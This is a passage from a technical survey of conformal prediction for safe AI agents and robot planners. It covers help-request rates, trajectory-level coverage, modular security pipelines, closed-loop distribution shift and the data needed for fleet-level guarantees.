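The second method adds options until their total confidence passes a threshold, which Ren and colleagues tuned to give the same planning error. Requests for help accumulate over an episode as misses do. If a trial has three decisions and the requests are independent, asking at 58% of steps means asking at least once in 93% of trials, close to the measured 92%. The guarantee doesn't limit this share, and at 92% a person has to be available for almost every trial.

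With a worse language model, the robot asks for help more often, but its success rate does not fall. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, switching to GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters regardless of their content, left the share of correct plans at 87% but raised the share of cases in which the robot asked for help from 67% to 86%.

### Routes of different lengths

A navigation agent that follows written directions through a building doesn't know in advance how many decisions it will make. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP* (episode-normalized conformal prediction), calibrate such agents on whole routes. At each viewpoint the agent either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, and a neural network policy gives each of these actions a probability.

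1. At each step, compute the basic score of the correct action, for example one minus its probability p.
2. Divide it by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the policy's favourite action.
3. Score the episode by its largest value over all steps, however many there are.
4. Take the usual ranked score q of the n episodes. In a new episode, the set at each step contains every action whose divided score is at most q.

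The division makes the cut-off more lenient when the policy is unsure. With q = 0.5 and a favourite at 0.95, the set includes only actions with a probability of at least 0.475, so it contains just the favourite. With a favourite at 0.4, it contains every action with a probability of at least 0.2. Without the division, a cut-off of 0.5 would leave the second set empty.

Trajectory-level coverage is at least 1−δ when episodes are exchangeable, whatever their lengths, by the proof for the maximum score. But this guarantee is an average over episodes of all lengths. Long episodes have more steps at which a miss can occur, so their coverage may be below the target while that of short episodes is above it.

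Feliren and colleagues compared ENCP with the simpler practice of pooling all steps and treating each as a separate calibration example. They calibrated on buildings the policies had seen in training and tested on new ones. The table shows their results for DUET, one of four policies, on a standard set of routes. Coverage here is the average share of steps at which the set contained the right action.

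| Target | Pooled steps: coverage / average set size | ENCP: coverage / average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% / 2.6 | 96.5% / 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9% / 1.4 | 93.6% / 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% / 1.0 | 89.7% / 5.2 |

ENCP's per-step coverage is above the target in every row, as it was for every policy, data set and score tested. But the theorem concerns whole routes. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average trajectory coverage over 300 random splits was within 0.17 percentage points of the target. In new buildings it fell below the target for all but one of the six combinations of policy and data set. Trajectory coverage can be below the target even when per-step coverage is above it. For example, if each route has six decisions and at most one miss, missing 3.5% of the steps means that 21% of the routes contain a miss.

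Feliren and colleagues also simulated an agent that asks for help when its prediction set exceeds a chosen size. DUET alone reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes. Asking whenever the set held more than eight actions raised this to 91.1% at an ask rate of 32.3%, and asking whenever it held more than one gave 98.8% at 68.7%. The simulator always supplied the correct action, even when the set didn't contain it, so these success rates don't test coverage. With a limit of eight, the agent takes its top-ranked action whenever the set holds between one and eight, so it can act wrongly even when the set contains the correct action. They do not extend the guarantee to assisted runs, because a helper's corrections change what the agent sees afterwards.

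### Stages that can't be calibrated together

An agent may also consist of separately calibrated modules from different suppliers whose scores cannot be combined. Li (2026) considers a pipeline that monitors network traffic in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. A language model first sorts each flow into one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then names the variant of the attack. Li calls the probability of at least one miss in an episode the trajectory miscoverage rate.

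Calibrating both steps at δ/2 bounds this rate by δ. Average trajectory coverage across six language models and two data sets was 92.7%, against a target of 90%. One of the 12 combinations reached only 89.4%, which could be due to chance in the calibration. The test flows in each data set were all attacks of a single category, so these figures don't measure coverage on normal traffic.

With two steps, the exact miscoverage rate is the sum of the two miss rates minus the probability that both steps miss. If each step misses in 5% of runs and both miss in 2%, the rate is 8%, not 10%. An operator can use this overlap by computing an upper confidence limit on the share of runs with any miss from an audit (a log of past runs with known true labels). With 3,500 logged flows for one data set and 1,376 for the other, this limit averaged 8.6%. With 397 and 109 flows, it averaged 12.4%, worse than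 the 10% from the union bound, which requires no log.

For three steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a rate that is too low. Suppose all three steps miss together in 5% of runs and never miss otherwise. The miss rates sum to 15%, and each of the three pairs overlaps in 5% of runs, so subtracting all three overlaps gives zero. Li therefore subtracts only overlaps that link the steps without forming a loop, here those of steps 1 and 2 and of steps 2 and 3. This gives 15% − 10% = 5%, which is correct in this case, and the method never gives a rate that is too low.

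The overlap can also be an artefact of the labels. In Li's original design, the second label was a fixed renaming of the first, so the two steps missed on the same flows and the correlation between their misses was 0.78. With a real second task, the average correlation fell to 0.30, and it was close to zero for one data set.

When all the raw scores are available, Li recommends calibrating the largest score over the stages instead. Kotte (2026) does this in *PASC* for a pipeline that finds names in a text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. At a target of 90%, Kotte reports that all three stages were covered in 96.4% of cases, against 93.4% with the union bound and 86.5% with separate calibration. However, the scores in that experiment measure the models' confidence in their own outputs, not in the correct labels. A stage that is confidently wrong counts as covered, so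 the figures do not measure how often the sets contained the correct labels.

### Misses and requests for help

Counting misses requires the true labels, which aren't available while an agent is running, but requests for help can be counted immediately. Li therefore distinguishes the miscoverage rate from the escalation rate, the share of episodes in which the agent asks for help at least once. The conformal guarantee bounds only the miscoverage rate. An agent whose sets always contain every option never misses but asks for help every time, while an agent that always outputs a single wrong option misses every time without ever asking.

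The food-sorting robot asked for help in 92% of trials and had a wrong plan in 24%. Li does not compute the escalation rate, but the set sizes suggest it would be close to the miscoverage rate. Fewer than 0.1% of the sets held more than one label. At the first step, about 3.6% of the sets were empty, while the miss rates reported for the 12 combinations average about 4.0%. So the agent would have acted on a wrong label without asking in roughly 0.4% of flows.

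The number of requests can also reveal a change in the data. When Li tested each calibrated first step on the other data set, the sets missed the true label for every test flow, even where the model's top-ranked label was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator would have seen requests rise sharply without knowing any true labels. But if the agent replaced an empty set with its top-ranked option, as ENCP does, the operator would lose this signal. Not every shift produces the signal either, because a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar data can output single wrong labels without increasing the number of requests. One of Li's models put at least one label in the set for 4.3% of the unfamiliar flows, and none of those sets contained the right one.

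### What "covered" leaves out

Coverage means that the set contained the right option, as defined by the calibration data. For the navigation agents, the right option is the next move on a reference route. A set containing that move counts as covered even if the move brings the robot too close to a pedestrian, and a set without it counts as a miss even if it offers a harmless detour.

The set may also contain a dangerous option along with the right one, such as the metal bowl along with the plastic one. Asking for help makes this safe only if the helper notices the danger. Ren and colleagues assume a faithful helper, a text that describes all the relevant objects, and a robot that succeeds at whatever it attempts. In their kitchen experiment, 87% of the plans were correct, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

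In network security, the harm may come from a step after the labels are predicted. Li mentions automated responses, such as blocking or quarantining traffic, as a possible third stage but does not test one. An agent could identify an attack correctly, with the right label in both of its prediction sets, then block the source address and cut off hundreds of legitimate users who share it. To claim safety, the engineer would have to label the calibration options by their consequences and score the response as well as the diagnosis.

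## Does the guarantee hold once the controller acts on it?

An engineer records pedestrians in the square, calibrates a radius and gives it to the planner. The planner then drives the robot along paths that don't occur in the recordings, and people who see it coming slow down or step aside. This changes the forecast errors, so the engineer needs a new radius, which changes the robot's path again. Stationary obstacles cause a similar problem, because a robot that keeps further away from a chair sees it from distances and angles that may be missing from the calibration images.

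Lindemann and colleagues rule out this circularity in their safety proof by assuming that the robot doesn't influence the other agents. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

Suppose the engineer records 10,000 episodes while the robot is parked at the edge of the square. The largest forecast error is 0.3 metres in 96% of them and 0.9 metres in the rest. With δ = 0.05 and one score per episode, the radius is 0.3 metres, and 96% of new episodes have no miss as long as the robot stays parked.

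Now the robot crosses the square, staying 0.8 metres from every predicted position. In 30% of episodes, independently of other prediction errors, somebody steps 0.6 metres aside to let it pass. Each sidestep is a miss, so the share of episodes without a miss falls to 0.7 × 96%, or 67%. If a fifth of these people step towards the robot's path instead of away from it, they end up 0.2 metres from the robot, which alone causes a violation in 6% of episodes. More recordings with a parked robot would give the same radius.

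### Regions for every distribution within a set distance

Lindemann and colleagues suggest robust conformal prediction for such shifts, which enlarges the radius until coverage holds under every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. With the total variation distance, used above for monitors, the engineer calibrates at δ−ε. This distance suits a shift that changes a few episodes completely, but not a crowd in which everybody reacts a little. If every error in the example grew by one centimetre, the total variation distance would be 1 and no correction would be possible, although a radius one centimetre larger would be enough.

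The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for both kinds of change. Suppose that at most 2% of episodes change arbitrarily and that the errors in all others grow by at most 0.1 metres. The engineer calibrates at δ = 0.03 and adds 0.1 metres to the radius. A new error can then exceed the enlarged radius only in the 2% of episodes that changed arbitrarily or in the 3% where the old error would have exceeded the original radius, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

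The master's thesis *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Calibrating at 2.5% instead of 5% protects against a divergence of about 0.01. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, that is a shift of about 4 centimetres in the average. Protecting against a 13-centimetre shift, which is a divergence of 0.1, requires calibrating at 0.27% with roughly 370 recordings.

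Prashar's planner applies the larger regions only to vehicles whose behaviour no longer fits the training data. The thesis reports that this was safer and less conservative in a traffic simulator. However, a vehicle must behave unusually before the planner can flag it, so its region may still be too small when the vehicle begins to react.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the distance itself by calibrating on synthetic data that match the current conditions. Their planner works in four steps:

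1. Train a diffusion model to generate forecast errors for a given value of an observable quantity, such as traffic density.
2. During the run, measure this quantity and generate errors for its current value.
3. Calibrate the largest scaled error over all planning times, forecast steps and agents.
4. Enlarge the threshold to allow for the distance r between the generated and the real errors.

If r is large enough and the planner finds a solution at every step, the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1−δ. To estimate r, the engineer needs some data from the new conditions or similar ones.

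The experiments tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, in ten environments that differed increasingly from the calibration one. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. With δ = 0.1, the method of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once on the original environment, often violated the safety distance when the robot fixed its path in advance. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen. The two robust versions kept near-perfect safety and 90% coverage in all ten environments.

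On Rahaman and colleagues' computer, replanning with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples took up to half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds without them. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, but a step in their simulation lasts an eighth of a second. The shifts in this test came from the obstacles' goals and speeds, and they leave shifts caused by the robot itself to future work. For those, the right distance depends on the plan, which depends on the radius.

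### Recalibrating in rounds

An obvious response is to drive with the new radius, record again, recalibrate, and repeat until the radius stops changing. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, analyse this procedure and call the problem "endogenous distribution shift". They start with a planner that has no margin for forecast errors. In each round, they record interactions with the current planner. For each number of steps ahead, they score each interaction by its largest forecast error over the episode. They then smooth the resulting thresholds and pass them to the planner.

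Whether the procedure settles depends on how strongly people react. Suppose people step aside less when the robot keeps its distance, so a robot using radius r needs a radius of 1 − 0.5r metres. Starting from zero and without smoothing, the radii are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching 0.667. Every second radius, starting with the first, is too small. If the robot needed 1.2 − r metres instead, the radius would alternate between 0 and 1.2 forever.

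Binny and Dixit prove that repeated rounds converge to a single stable distribution, where the safety guarantee holds, if L_MPC × L_CP < 1. Here L_MPC bounds how much the trajectory distribution changes per unit change in the radius, and L_CP bounds how much the calibrated radius changes per unit change in that distribution. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

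They measure the change in distribution by the average distance the trajectories would have to move (the 1-Wasserstein distance), and argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions. But a quantile can change by much more than this average distance. If 95% of the errors are 0.2 metres and 5% are 1 metre, the 95% quantile is 0.2 metres. Moving one episode in a thousand from 0.2 metres to 1 metre changes the average by 0.8 millimetres and the quantile by 0.8 metres, 1,000 times as much. Real errors are spread more smoothly, but the condition needs checking on the data.

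*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such results establish convergence rather than coverage after each policy update. An engineer can avoid relying on convergence by freezing the planner and its radius after some round and recording fresh episodes. Since the planner no longer changes, these episodes are exchangeable with later ones. If r is the frozen radius and C is the radius calibrated on the fresh episodes, the probability that C ≤ r and a new episode has an error above r is at most δ. If r is exactly the stable value, C exceeds r about half the time, so the frozen radius should be somewhat larger.

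### Bounding each update

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim to keep every round safe, including the first. Their robot fixes its plan before each run. The method relies on a limit β on how much the plan affects the other agents. If the control inputs of two plans differ by at most d at any step, the same pedestrian with the same intentions follows paths under the two plans that differ by at most βd at any time. Her largest forecast error therefore also changes by at most βd.

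The first radius must be large enough to be safe from the start. Each round then has three steps:

1. Run the current plan n times and score each run by its largest forecast error.
2. Take a quantile Q of these scores, at a stricter level than 1−δ, so that the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence over the recordings. For 1,000 runs, δ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Q is the 939th smallest score.
3. Choose the next radius r′ so that r′ ≥ Q + β × (change in the plan).

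The third step is circular, because the next plan depends on r′. One solution is to search for the smallest r′ that satisfies the inequality. The other assumes that changing the radius by one metre changes the control inputs by at most L_U. With κ = β × L_U and the current radius r, the condition becomes r′ ≥ Q + κ|r′ − r|. When Q is below r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (Q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, Q = 0.6 metres and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 0.88 metres. If Q stays at 0.6, the following radii are 0.66 and 0.61 metres. The radius shrinks gradually because a sudden change in the plan could provoke a reaction that nobody has recorded. If Q is above r, the radius has to grow, which is possible only if κ < 1. Otherwise, each centimetre added to the radius can change behaviour enough to require at least another centimetre.

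The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the next plan is safe for the whole run with probability at least 1−δ, provided the planner finds one. None of the methods calibrated once can give this episode-level guarantee for a robot that influences its surroundings. The guarantee depends on β, which is hard to know for people. There is no useful β for a pedestrian who crosses or waits depending on a small change in the car's speed. The limit also grows with the length of the run. Suppose that moving the robot by one metre moves a pedestrian by at most one centimetre in the next step of 0.1 seconds, and that her earlier displacement neither grows nor fades. If the new plan differs in speed by 0.1 metres per second, her position can differ by 0.5 metres after 100 steps and by 2 metres after 200.

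Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, over 50 steps with a coverage target of 90%. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. With their full method, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target in every round. When they recalibrated in each round but left out the term for the change in the plan, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and coverage near zero. Coverage fell so far because the simulation has little randomness. After 50 steps, the random part of the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 metres in each direction, so she reacts nearly the same way in every run.

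In the second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, and the drone made better progress towards its goal than with the other methods. None of the methods caused a collision, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones being trained to avoid collisions. They used κ = 0.6, although their convergence theorem requires κ < 1/3. To keep the drone safe from all five others at once, they calibrated a radius for each and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each drone separately, but by the union bound only 50% for all five together. Scoring each run by the largest error over all the drones would have guaranteed 90% for all five together.

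Another approach reweights the old recordings. Suppose the robot passed people on the left or the right with equal probability in the recordings, and the new policy passes on the left 90% of the time. Recordings with a left pass then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others 0.2. This requires no limit on how people react, because the recordings include their reactions to both kinds of pass. However, the weights multiply over the decisions in an episode. After ten passes, a recording with only left passes counts 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as much as one with only right passes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a policy already known to be safe, describes the difficulty of computing such weights in high-dimensional problems as the main obstacle to using these methods in practice. Reweighting also fails if the new policy takes an action that the old one never took.

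### Calibrating over every state

If the obstacles don't move, the engineer can remove the robot's policy from the calibration altogether. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, do this for a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs it detects, and the calibration determines how much to enlarge the boxes:

1. Collect 400 simulated rooms in which the true positions of the chairs are known.
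2. In each room, run the detector from every state in a fixed set of 400 sampled robot states.
3. Score the room by the smallest enlargement at which the boxes contain all the visible parts of the chairs from all of these states.
4. Take a ranked score over the rooms, at a level strict enough for 99% confidence over the calibration set.

The score is a maximum over states, just as the trajectory scores above are maxima over time steps. If the enlargement is sufficient in a new room, the boxes are correct from every state in the set, regardless of which ones the planner visits or in what order. The engineer can therefore change the planner without recalibrating. Parts of the room that the robot can't see count as blocked. If the planner never leaves the known free space, the probability of a collision in a new room is at most the chosen 15%.

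If the boxes from all states are correct, the robot can also combine its views. Every box then contains the chair, so their overlap does too, and the planner needs to avoid only the overlap. This matters because the boxes were enlarged by 0.75 metres in a room 8 metres wide.

Mei and colleagues compared this with a calibration that limits misdetections on average over rooms and states. That calibration enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 metres.

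| Test | Rooms | Collisions, averaged over states | Collisions, all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard planner | 100 | 14% | 0% |
| Simulation, planner weighted towards the goal | 100 | 2% | 0% |
| Real robot, 0.4 metres per second | 30 | 50% | 10% |
| Real robot, 1.5 metres per second | 15 | 67% | 20% |

The reported 40% safety gain on the real robot is the difference between 90% and 50% of trials without a collision. Three collisions in 15 fast trials (20%) exceed the allowed 15%, but chance could easily explain one extra collision. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to the real robot, because Mei and colleagues calibrated in simulation and relied on depth measurements to keep the two settings similar.

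With the averaged calibration, changing the planner's weights raised misdetections from 54% to 64% of rooms, while collisions fell. Mei and colleagues present this as an effect of closed-loop distribution shift. But much of the excess over the permitted 15% would occur without any shift, because the averaged calibration limits misdetections per state, not per run.

The approach doesn't carry over to pedestrians. The engineer can return to the same room and look at the same chair from 400 places, but a recording of the square shows how people reacted to the one path the robot took. Only a simulator can replay the same afternoon with a different path, and then the guarantee depends on whether simulated people react as real ones do.

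### When the planner finds no solution

The planner theorems above also assume that the planner finds a solution at every step. As with a monitor's guarantee about its "safe" verdicts, δ bounds only a joint probability, here the probability that the planner finds a solution at every step and a violation occurs. If the planner finds a solution at every step of a run with probability p, the violation rate among such runs is at most δ/p. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.8, this bound is 0.0625.

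The proof does not limit the violation rate in the other 20% of runs. If a fallback controller violates the safety distance in a share f of them, the overall rate is at most 0.05 + 0.2f, or 7% for f = 10%. If the engineer knows nothing about the fallback, f could be 1, so the limit is 25%. The ACI planner in the frisbee test lacked a solution in about one run in five, so a p of 0.8 is realistic for some planners.

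The length of the look-ahead affects how often the controller's problem becomes infeasible. Only the one-step discs matter for the safety proof, so the survey by Lindemann and colleagues favours a short look-ahead as long as the problem remains feasible. But a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and looks half a second ahead plans only the next metre of its path. If it needs 1.5 metres to stop, it can reach a state where every available input leads into a disc.

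A planner is recursively feasible if a solution at the first step implies a solution at every later step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* achieves this by planning to the end of the mission at every step and never ruling out a position it previously allowed for a given step. Its single score covers the discs for every combination of planning time and future step, 5,050 of them for 100 steps. With probability at least 1−δ, all of these discs contain the pedestrian. The discs for step 40 made at time zero and time ten are then both correct, so a position outside at least one of them is safe, and the planner can avoid whichever is less restrictive.

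As a result, the rest of the previous step's plan remains valid at the current step. Each of its positions was outside some earlier disc, and being outside that disc is still enough. The robot's motion must be exactly predictable, or it may not reach those positions. In an episode with a miss, the planner still has a solution, but it may be unsafe, which is the failure that δ allows for. The method still assumes that the robot doesn't influence the pedestrians.

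The difficulty moves to the first step, when the robot needs a plan for the whole mission. Lindemann and colleagues could not find such a plan in CARLA. If the robot has no plan at the start, it can stay parked, which is easier than finding a way out of a crowd. But the bound δ/p still applies to the trips it makes.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can include an emergency stop in every plan. It applies an input only if the robot could then brake to a halt without entering a disc. If it finds no such plan at the next step, it carries out the stop it has already checked. This is enough for Mei and colleagues because the chairs don't move, so a free place to stop remains free. Their planner avoids every state from which a collision is inevitable.

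Among pedestrians, a stop relies on discs for several steps ahead. If braking takes five steps, the proof needs about 500 discs for a 100-step episode instead of 100. The union bound then requires 9,999 recordings, whereas a single score over all the discs still requires 19. Even a perfect stop doesn't keep people half a metre away, because somebody can walk up to a stationary robot. The designer has to plan for people approaching, or count a violation only when the robot is too close while moving. Sudden stops also surprise people, so the recordings should include such stops.

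### When a person steps in

The fallback may be a human who takes over the controls or tells the robot what to do. Ren and colleagues restrict their helper's choices so that assisted runs still match the calibration data, but a safety driver's choices are not restricted this way.

Suppose a controller completes 99 test runs without a violation, but the driver brakes in six of them. With zero failures, the certification formula gives a failure probability of 1/100, or 1%. This is a fair estimate for the controller with the same driver on board. For the controller alone, the engineer should count the six interventions as failures, which gives 7/100, or 7%. Some of those six runs might have ended safely, but the recordings can't show which. Leaving them out would again give about 1%, because only the 93 runs that the driver considered harmless would remain. Even the 7% assumes that the driver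 braked before every violation that would otherwise have happened, and that people in the square behave the same whether or not they see somebody at the wheel.

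## How much data does an episode-level claim need, and how many episodes does it cover?

An engineer who freezes the planner and records 19 fresh episodes can calibrate a radius with 95% trajectory-level coverage. That 95% is an average over possible sets of recordings, so the radius from any one set may cover well under 95% of new episodes.

### The coverage of one calibration set

Suppose the recordings are independent and no two scores are equal. With 19 recordings and δ = 0.05, the radius is the largest recorded score. It covers less than 90% of new episodes exactly when all 19 recordings came from the 90% of episodes with the smallest scores. The probability of this is

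0.9^19 ≈ 13.5%.

In general, if we replace each score by its percentile among all possible episodes, the n recorded scores become n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the radius is the k-th smallest of them, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉, and it follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l = ⌊(n+1)δ⌋. Its mean is 1 − l/(n+1), which is at least 1−δ. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set yields low coverage.

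| Recorded episodes (δ = 0.05) | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that it is below 95% | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 38% | 13.5% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 48% | Under 0.0001% |

With more recordings, coverage tends to fall short of 95% by less, but the chance that it falls short does not drop. That chance approaches one half because the distribution of coverage narrows around 95%. For a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a typical range of 88% to 92% with 1,000 calibration examples. Much tighter control takes many more examples. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, needed 72,347 to keep coverage within half a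 point of 95% with a failure probability of one in a billion. With 95% confidence, about 7,300 would be enough.

### Stating a confidence level

A claim about one particular radius therefore needs a second number: with confidence 1−η over the recordings, the radius covers at least a share 1−δ of new episodes. If the radius is the largest of n scores, it falls short of this with probability (1−δ)^n, so the claim requires

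(1−δ)^n ≤ η, or n ≥ ln(1/η) / ln(1/(1−δ)).

For δ = η = 0.05, this means 59 recordings instead of 19.

With more data, the engineer can use a score below the largest. Among 1,000 recordings, the ordinary rule picks the 951st smallest score, but 95% confidence requires the 962nd, based on the Beta distribution. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) calls choosing the lowest rank that meets the confidence requirement the small-sample beta correction.

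*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) also adds a confidence level, because its controller keeps one calibration set throughout closed-loop operation. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, to raise the quantile level by √(ln(1/η)/(2n)). With 1,000 recordings and δ = η = 0.05, this selects the 989th smallest score. The increase must be smaller than δ, so at these settings the method needs at least 600 recordings, ten times as many as the exact calculation.

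The same restatement works for complete missions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) proves that a robot completes its task safely with a chosen probability, averaged over calibration sets. It then gives a version for one fixed calibration set, with a Beta quantile in place of the average.

### From one episode to a fleet

A company that runs 1,000 episodes at δ = 0.05 should expect up to 50 of them to contain a miss. If misses in different episodes were independent, the number would rarely be far above 50. But all 1,000 episodes use the same radius, so if it is too small, many more than 50 could contain a miss.

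With 19 recordings, a miss in one new episode makes a miss in the next almost twice as likely. The first new episode has a miss with probability 1/20, the nominal rate. Both new episodes have a miss only if their scores are the two largest of the 21, which has probability 1/210. Given a miss in the first, the probability of a miss in the second is therefore (1/210)/(1/20) = 20/210, or about 9.5%.

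*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of episodes with a miss follows a beta-binomial distribution. With 19 calibration recordings, there is a 13.5% chance that more than 100 of 1,000 episodes contain a miss and a 17% chance that fewer than ten do. With 1,000 recordings, the standard deviation is 9.7 episodes, compared with 6.9 if the episodes were independent. Dependence between episodes can also mislead an operator who looks for unusual ones. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that it invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool evidence from many tests.

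Now suppose ten robots each cross the square 20 times a day for 50 days, and the company wants at most a 5% chance of any miss across all 10,000 episodes. The union bound, applied to episodes as it was to steps, requires a failure level of 0.05/10,000 = 0.0005% per episode, which takes 199,999 recordings.

A direct rank argument gives a slightly better answer. If the radius is the largest of n recorded scores, some new episode has a miss only if the largest of all n+m scores belongs to one of the m new episodes. Therefore

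P(any miss in m episodes) = m/(n+m),

and keeping this at or below ε requires n ≥ m(1−ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05 the company needs 19 recordings for each episode it intends to run, here 190,000. At the fleet's pace of 200 episodes a day, collecting them would take 950 days, for a deployment of 50.

### Rare failures

The same arithmetic applies to certifying a finished controller by counting its failures. The certification method's bound is (k+1)/(N+1) for k failures in N runs, so a claim of one failure in 10,000 needs 9,999 failure-free runs. As with the 99-run test, a worse controller can pass by luck. One that fails three times in 10,000 runs on average passes about 5% of the time.

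Using the Clopper–Pearson limit, the engineer needs 29,956 failure-free runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,400. Dietrich and colleagues call testing a fixed design this way the holdout method.

They object to another paper that, like Tabbara and colleagues, sets the conformal failure level from the observed failure count. A valid version must hold for every possible number of failures at once, so it divides η by the number of runs plus one. In their test on regions for a simulated nonlinear oscillator, the holdout bound on the miss rate averaged 2.26% with 1,500 samples, and the conformal bound averaged 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.73% and 0.84%. The gap is much larger for very rare failures. After 29,956 failure-free runs, the conformal version at 95% confidence certifies only that the failure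 rate is at most 4.4 in 10,000. However, the conformal method can adjust a region that fits badly, whereas the holdout method only measures the region it is given.

A safety requirement may also limit failures per hour of operation. At ten steps per second, a 100-step episode lasts ten seconds, so a limit of one failure in a million hours is a limit of one in 360 million episodes. Even without a confidence level, the engineer needs about a million failure-free hours, or 114 years of uninterrupted driving by one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect them in six weeks if nobody changed the software during that time.

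Simulation produces runs faster, but at these levels it must be extremely accurate. To claim a failure rate of δ using a simulator that misrepresents a fraction ε of episodes, the engineer would have to calibrate at δ−ε, which is zero if both δ and ε are one in 10,000.

Ordinary driving logs are hard to use for calibration when the score depends on the true state. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) calibrates a robot's errors in estimating its own state, using one score per run. The robot doesn't know its true state during operation, so the method needs calibration runs in which the state was fully measured.

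### Night driving

More recordings don't protect a minority of episodes that differ from the rest. Suppose 4% of the fleet's episodes take place at night, and the largest forecast error in an episode is always 0.9 metres at night but never more than 0.3 metres by day. At δ = 0.05, a large set of recordings gives a radius of at most 0.3 metres, so every night episode has a miss, and a robot that works only at night has zero episode-level coverage.

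*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues for measuring how far a method is from covering each input separately. For a few conditions known in advance, such as day and night, it is simpler to calibrate each one separately. Here, calibrating on night recordings alone gives a night radius of 0.9 metres, and the day radius stays at 0.3 metres.

Each group then needs its own data. At δ = 0.05, the night group needs 19 episodes, and a company that records whatever happens will have to record about 475 to get them. It can instead record at night on purpose, because each group's guarantee requires exchangeability only within the group.

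The number of groups doubles with each two-way distinction. Day or night, dry or wet, and quiet or crowded make eight groups, which need 152 recordings. If the company wants 95% confidence that all eight radii reach 95% coverage, it can allow each a failure probability of 0.05/8. That takes 99 recordings per group, or 792 in total. A miss rate of one in 10,000 in every group takes 79,992 recordings, even without a confidence level. Ten two-way distinctions would make 1,024 groups, many of which the company might never observe.

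When the robot can't tell which group it is dealing with, for example when a child is behind a parked van, the engineer has to use the largest of the groups' radii everywhere.

When the group is the label to be predicted, such as the type of a network attack, each candidate label gets its own threshold. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) compares a new case with the recordings of each label, so the coverage holds for every label separately. However, the threshold for a label with few recordings must be set from those few alone. Zwart does the same for two classes and lets the user choose a different failure level and confidence for each. He also sets aside a second, independent set of labelled cases to estimate how often the fixed rule abstains or commits to a wrong answer, because two rules with equal coverage can differ greatly in both rates.

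### What sampling says about reachable states

Night driving was in the recordings, but an engineer may also want to know about states that no recording contains. The reachable set is all the states the system can be in at a given time, starting from any permitted initial state. A sampling method estimates this set by drawing initial states at random, simulating each run and building a region around the endpoints. Conformal prediction or a similar method then bounds the probability that a new run ends outside the region.

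*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows how little can be inferred from this probability about the shape of the set. Suppose that one starting position in 10,000 leads the robot through an open door into a stairwell. A region that leaves out the stairwell covers 99.99% of runs and satisfies any guarantee at δ = 0.05, but the robot can still reach a state metres outside it. The 0.01% also depends on the distribution of starting positions, which could change if the company moved the charging station next to that door and the robot started there every morning.

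They therefore ask how many samples are needed to estimate the set to within a distance r, so that no reachable state is further than r from the estimate and no part of the estimate is further than r from a reachable state. This is impossible in general, since a thin enough spike can escape any number of samples. They assume that the initial set has no such spikes, that the sampling neglects no part of it, and that the dynamics can pull two nearby starting states apart by at most a factor s, which grows exponentially with time. If the initial set has the volume of a ball of radius R in d dimensions, then with fewer than

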